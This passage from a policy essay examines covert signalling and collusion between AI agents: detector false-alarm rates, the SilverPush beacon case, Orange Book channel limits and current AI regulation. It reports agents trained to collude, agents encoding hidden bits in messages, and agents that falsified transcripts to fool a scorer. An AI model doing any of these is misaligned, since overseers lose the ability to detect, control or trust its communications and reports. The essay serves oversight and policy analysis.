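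Inspecting one part of an agent is not enough. Chu divides agent systems into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and its coordination with other agents, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, reading every prompt would not have exposed the models that Mohsin and Rahman trained to collude. But many attacks leave traces in more than one layer. The code in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues depended on both the messages and the memory, so an operator could have disrupted it by interfering with either.

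### Why most alarms would be false

Nobody knows how common covert exchanges between agents are, but they are probably rare, and this makes even a good detector hard to use. As an illustration, suppose that agents have a million exchanges and 10 of them are covert. A detector catches all 10 and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 innocent exchanges, so the share of alarms that are real is

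$$\frac{10}{10 + 1{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

or, more exactly, slightly under 1%. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, one person would need about four weeks of full-time work to get through them all.

Existing detectors would do worse. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best probe that Mohsin and Rahman tested caught 70% of attempts, which in the illustration would mean 7 real alarms among roughly 1,000 false ones. The false positive rate can also rise when a probe is moved from one task to another. In their tests, a threshold set for 1% gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. If the rate in the illustration rose by the same factors, there would be 2,500 to 4,000 false alarms.

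The false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. Confirming that rate would take around 300,000 innocent exchanges without a false alarm. Mohsin and Rahman had 3,894 innocent episodes, a large number for this field.

An operator can make a larger share of alarms real by judging pairs of agents instead of single exchanges. If the million exchanges came from 10,000 pairs, and one pair was responsible for all 10 covert ones, the same false positive rate would give about 10 false alarms for each real alarm. The detector would then have to detect 10 covert exchanges among that pair's 100. Agents that often changed partners would be harder to catch this way.

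A second test can also help. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent cases, it would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about 10, the same as the number of real alarms. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two tests that both look for odd wording would probably be wrong about the same messages.

The second test should therefore look for something else, and Anwar and colleagues suggest using fast statistical checks to select cases for their own, slower method. Arp and colleagues could determine whether each of their 39 SilverPush matches was real by examining the app's code. But someone who reads a flagged message between two agents may see nothing wrong with it, even if the flag is correct. The investigator can get more definite evidence by replaying the exchange with a different message and checking whether the receiver then acts differently from a trusted agent.

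## Rules on beacons, covert channels and AI agents

Replaying exchanges and investigating alarms cost money, so many operators will probably do them only if a customer or a law requires it. US regulators asked much less of beacon app developers, mainly that they tell users what the apps did.

### The FTC and SilverPush

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, described SilverPush to the FTC in October 2015, shortly before the agency's workshop on cross-device tracking, the linking of one person's phone, computer and television. In its *Comments for November 2015 Workshop on Cross-Device Tracking* (2015), CDT objected that people could not opt out of SilverPush's tracking, partly because the company refused to name the apps that contained its code. CDT wrote that "6-7 apps" used the software as of April 2015 and that the company monitored 18 million phones. Some later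 press reports gave the number of apps as 67, apparently because of a dropped hyphen.

CDT argued that companies unable to give people notice and control should not track them across devices. If they did so anyway, CDT wanted the FTC to consider whether the practice was unfair.

According to WilmerHale's *Commission Examines Privacy and Cybersecurity Issues Associated With Emerging Cross-Device Tracking Technology*, panellists at the November 16, 2015 workshop mentioned audio beacons but did not think companies were using them widely. They also noted how hard it was for consumers to find out which tracking methods an app used. In comments filed after the workshop, the privacy group EPIC (2015) urged the FTC to investigate device tracking and to ban cross-device tracking of minors. EPIC already had a complaint pending about "always on" devices.

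In March 2016 FTC staff wrote to 12 developers whose apps in Google's store appeared to contain SilverPush's code. Staff had installed the apps and compared their code with a demonstration that SilverPush had published. The apps requested microphone access, although no feature seemed to need it, and staff found no mention of beacons anywhere, including during set-up and in privacy policies. The FTC did not name the developers. In Archer News' *Company behind controversial ‘listening’ app says it’s quitting the business*, a spokesman explained that naming them could make them look guilty when they had only received a warning.

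EPIC's *FTC Issues Warning on Cross-Device Tracking and Surveillance Apps* describes the letters as an apparent response to two of EPIC's complaints. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. By EPIC's account, one complaint concerned cross-device tracking in general and the other concerned always-listening devices. CDT had named SilverPush and described it in detail. The only news source cited in the FTC letter is a Forbes article about SilverPush, published on the day of the workshop.

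### What the developers had done wrong

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC's argument rested on deception. A developer might break the law if its app let third parties monitor what Americans watched but the developer stated or implied, in the app's interface or elsewhere, that the app did not. Because the offence would be the false impression rather than the listening, a developer could comply by adding an honest notice, as the FTC encouraged, and changing nothing else.

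The FTC's general 1983 policy on deception covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, so a quiz app that asked for microphone access without mentioning television might still deceive its users. The letters left open whether saying nothing would be deceptive by itself.

The FTC could also have argued that the tracking was unfair, as CDT had suggested. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This argument doesn't depend on what the company said. In February 2017, the FTC accused the television maker Vizio of both unfairness and deception. Vizio's sets had recorded what their owners watched, and the company paid $2.2 million to settle with the FTC and New Jersey. A year earlier, SilverPush had defended itself by telling Archer News that the data collected by Vizio, Google, Facebook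 and others was "far more intrusive" than its own.

FTC staff warned SilverPush's developers without finding that anyone had broken the law, and the developers paid no penalty. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The violation was also still hypothetical, because SilverPush said that no programming aimed at American households contained its beacons. The FTC cited the company's public statement in the Forbes article for this, so it may not have checked independently. Staff promised to keep monitoring the apps, but there appears to be no public record of what they found.

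### Why SilverPush gave up beacons

Techdirt's *Silverpush Stops Using Sneaky, Inaudible TV Audio Tracking Beacons After FTC Warning* reports that SilverPush announced its exit from the beacon business two days after the FTC's warning letters. Piyush Bhatt, a product manager at SilverPush, told Forbes that this was a "business decision" unrelated to the FTC or to privacy, although the timing suggests the letters prompted the exit. In 2017 the founder, Hitesh Chawla, told Ars Technica that the company had abandoned ad tracking in late 2015, months before the letters.

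Neither man was a neutral witness. A company under criticism has good reason to deny that a regulator forced it to act, and Chawla gave his date while disputing the count of 234 apps. His date also fits poorly with a message from the History GK app to SilverPush's server, timestamped January 2016, which Mavroudis and colleagues reproduced. This doesn't prove him wrong, because an old app might keep sending reports after the company had lost interest in them.

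SilverPush may have had little American business to end. It maintained that it did no work with US developers, and nobody has shown that an American broadcaster played its beacons. The technology may also have been disappointing, since compression could remove the tones before they reached a viewer's phone. SilverPush's next product, Parallels, avoided this problem by monitoring public television broadcasts itself and sending mobile adverts at the same moment. It could not tell who was watching, but it did not need anyone's microphone.

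Bad publicity probably contributed more to SilverPush's exit than the FTC's letters did. It began in November 2015, before the exit in either account, and gave app developers a reason to drop the code even where the FTC had no authority. The letters may have hastened the exit or just prompted SilverPush to announce it. Weak technology would help explain why the company gave up so easily, but no one has published the sales figures or advertisers' results that could test this explanation.

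The receivers remained on people's phones after the company left the business. In May 2017, Ars Technica reported that five apps Arp and colleagues had listed as examples were still in Google's store, and that none of their privacy policies disclosed the tracking. Google said its rules required developers to disclose comprehensively what data they collected, but did not answer when asked why these five had not. Android's limits on background listening, introduced in 2018, presumably did more to stop such apps than the letters or the store's disclosure rule.

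### EU rules on access to people's devices

EU law would have made secret listening harder to defend. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get a person's informed consent before storing information on her device or accessing information already there, except in a few cases where the storage or access is necessary. A company can break this rule without making a misleading statement.

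The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, interpreted the rule broadly in its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023). Under its reading, the information does not have to be personal, and there is no minimum amount or storage time. A company also counts as gaining access to a device if it distributes software that then sends information back over the network. The board revised the guidelines in October 2024, but an updated note in Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) describes the changes as minimal.

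SilverPush's software read the phone's identifying number and the owner's account address, which is clearly access to stored information. The beacon's code is less obvious because it came from the television. But the app decoded the tone, held the result in memory and sent it to a server, and under the guidelines even a phone's short-term memory counts as storage. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice* explains that the draft also covered processing on the device when the results leave it. The board's examples don't include ultrasound, but this reasoning seems to fit it well.

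Consent also requires clear and comprehensive information, so a bare request to use the microphone would not have been enough. Shopkick, whose tones Arp and colleagues found in European shops, had a stronger position because shoppers started the listening themselves to earn a reward, but it would still have needed to explain any further use of the data. There appears to be no publicly known case of a European regulator penalising a company for ultrasonic beacons.

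The same article could apply to an AI agent installed on someone's phone or laptop that reads their files and sends the contents elsewhere, whether in plain language or in code. It also protects companies' devices. But it would do little about two agents signalling to each other on their operator's own servers, because that doesn't involve anyone else's device.

An operator might dispute its responsibility even when a customer's device is involved. The EDPB says the rule applies when a company "wishes to gain access" to information and actively takes steps to get it. The operator could argue that it wanted no such access and that its agent leaked the data without its knowledge. A regulator could answer that the operator chose to install the agent, and it is unclear who would win.

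The rule may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying EU data and privacy law, including the ePrivacy Directive. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the existing article applies for now.

### The Orange Book and its limits

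US government security engineers had dealt with covert channels long before this, without relying on anyone to disclose them. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, graded computer systems that handled secret information on a scale from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. From B2 upwards, developers had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels and determine the maximum capacity of each by measurement or engineering estimate. B3 added timing channels, and A1 required formal mathematical methods in the analysis.

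The Orange Book also gave guidance on how much leakage was too much:

| Maximum capacity of a channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| More than 100 bits per second | High, and unsuitable for a secure system |
| Less than 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit its use, where possible |

The upper figure came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The Department considered it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as those terminals normally printed text. It set the lower figure because closing every slow channel would have made computers too slow for their legitimate users. For channels between the two figures, developers had to weigh leakage against performance.

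A channel of 1 bit per second can carry about 10,800 characters a day, or a few pages of text. That might be tolerable if the worry is someone copying whole archives, but it is much less reassuring for short secrets such as Millen's 512-bit key.

AI agents could leak such a key without reaching even the threshold for auditing. The pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues conveyed about 1.9 bits per message. At one message a minute, the channel would carry about 0.03 bits per second, which is less than a third of the audit threshold but enough to leak the key in four and a half hours. Six hundred such pairs would together leak about 19 bits per second, although each pair's leak would look negligible. A useful limit for agents would therefore have to cover the total leaked over a secret's lifetime as well as the speed of each channel.

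The requirement to analyse channels survives in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), NIST's catalogue of security measures. Control SC-31 requires an organisation to identify possible covert storage or timing channels and "estimate the maximum bandwidth of those channels". Optional additions call for testing which channels an attacker could exploit, measuring their bandwidth in real operating conditions and reducing it to a limit the organisation chooses.

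SC-31 is not in the catalogue's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems. A US agency can therefore run a high-impact system without looking for covert channels, unless someone decides that the system needs this analysis. NIST recommends it mainly where information might cross between security domains, for instance from a system holding export-controlled data to an outside network. A team of agents that reads confidential files and writes to other companies' agents fits that description fairly well.

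Both documents require a developer to look for channels that a malicious program could use, whether or not the developer knows that anyone is using one. This duty suits agents much better than a duty to disclose known tracking. It is harder to meet for agents, though, because nobody can list every choice of wording that might carry a message, whereas the developer of a 1980s operating system could at least list the resources that programs shared.

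### What current AI rules require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't mention covert channels or collusion between AI systems. Its transparency rules are mostly about people. A provider must design a system so that a person talking to it knows it is an AI, unless this is obvious. In the GibberLink video, each voice agent would have had to tell a human caller that it was an AI, but the rules don't cover the messages the agents then exchanged as tones.

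One transparency rule requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that a machine can recognise them. People may not notice the marks, but they are not covert, because the law requires them and everyone involved can know about them. However, some marks may be embedded in the same fine detail or choice of words that an outbound filter tries to clean up. An operator that rewrites all its agents' messages might have to add the mark again afterwards.

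The Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. These systems must log events automatically and allow human oversight, and the companies using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also monitor the systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems, which is the closest the Act comes to addressing communication between agents. But lawmakers have postponed these duties, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. An agent that manages a warehouse or books hotel rooms would also often not count as high-risk.

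Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If two agents passed a password between them, that might cause no such harm until someone used the password.

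The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more explicit. Its safety chapter lists a tendency to collude with other AI models or systems among the possible sources of serious risk that companies should consider. It also suggests ways to make groups of agents safer, including specialised communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools. But the code doesn't prescribe a test for collusion or limit how much information agents may pass unseen. It is voluntary, although companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

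California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, doesn't mention collusion either, but its incident-reporting rule could cover some covert signalling. Companies that train the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to elicit it doesn't count. The biggest of these companies must also publish how they manage the risk that models they use internally will evade oversight.

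This provision would be hard to apply to the message board in OpenAI's research systems. Some agents falsified transcripts to fool a scoring program, which could count as deceiving the developer's monitoring. The exclusion for tests designed to see whether agents would deceive might not apply, because these were tests of hacking ability. Lawyers could still argue over whether the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. A slow leak of ordinary business secrets would fall well short of that threshold.

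New York's RAISE Act, which is scheduled to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Older state laws focus on bots' interactions with people. For example, a California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote.

NIST has begun work on agents. In August 2025 it proposed versions of its SP 800-53 controls adapted to AI, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agents. This work would be a natural place to require the covert channel analysis in SC-31, but NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so a control for agents would bind only companies that adopted it or whose customers required it.

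| Rule | Relevant duty | Names collusion or covert channels? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep logs, allow oversight, study interactions with other AI where relevant | No | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Test, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No | In force |
| EU code of practice | Consider collusion as a source of risk | Yes, collusion | Voluntary |
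| California's 2025 act | Report critical incidents, including some deception of monitoring | No | In force |
| SP 800-53, control SC-31 | Find covert channels and estimate their capacity | Yes, covert channels | Optional in most cases |

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised a company under any of these rules for covert signalling between AI agents. The European Commission has only been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August, and no case in deployment has been publicly confirmed. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and doesn't have to publish its first anonymous summary until 2027, so a company could already have reported a case without the public knowing.

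### Disclosure compared with logging, testing and reporting

The FTC could ask for disclosure because someone knew the facts to be disclosed. A developer that didn't understand the library it had added to its app could ask SilverPush. According to Chawla, the company's server received a signal each time a new phone activated the software. FTC staff could check a developer's statements by installing the app and reading its code.

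An operator gets no such signal when two of its agents begin to understand each other's habits of phrasing. It could truthfully announce that its agents exchange messages and that some might contain information it can't detect. But every operator could say the same, so customers couldn't use the notice to decide which agents to avoid.

A specific promise is more useful. If an operator advertised that its agents never shared one customer's data with another's, and this turned out to be false, it could violate Section 5 even if it had believed the claim, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising, so the operator would need some evidence, probably from testing, before making the promise. Unfortunately, it could avoid the problem by not making the promise.

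A duty to log doesn't require the operator to know or promise anything. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened on OpenAI's message board because the messages and the agents' reasoning still existed. Six months of records would have covered the events at OpenAI, which came to light within about ten weeks, but would not have helped in a case like the embassy attack in Belarus, which ESET first described publicly five years after it began.

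Logs create a privacy risk because they may contain the secrets the operator wants to protect. Keeping logs is also not enough to reveal a covert code.

Testing can find a channel before anyone exploits it. A developer could give two agents a secret, a reason to share it and regular feedback, then measure how much gets through. This resembles the analysis that the Orange Book required, and it works whether or not the agents intend to leak. The test can show that a channel exists but can't rule one out, and Metere's results with his own encoders have the same limitation. A developer's tests also might not cover the combinations of agents that customers put together, especially if the agents come from competing companies. The operator is better placed to test those combinations but often can't inspect the models.

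Reporting would spread knowledge of rare cases beyond the company that found them. The current duties generally begin when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, and that moment can be hard to identify. At OpenAI, some staff saw the first message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents knew it existed. If a deadline starts only when senior people understand a problem, they have little reason to make sure they hear about it.

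A practical rule would require companies to report a covert channel once they have confirmed it, for example by replaying messages, even if it has not yet caused harm. Requiring them to report every alarm would not help, because most alarms would probably be false. But if the law required reporting and not testing, only companies that chose to test would have anything to report.
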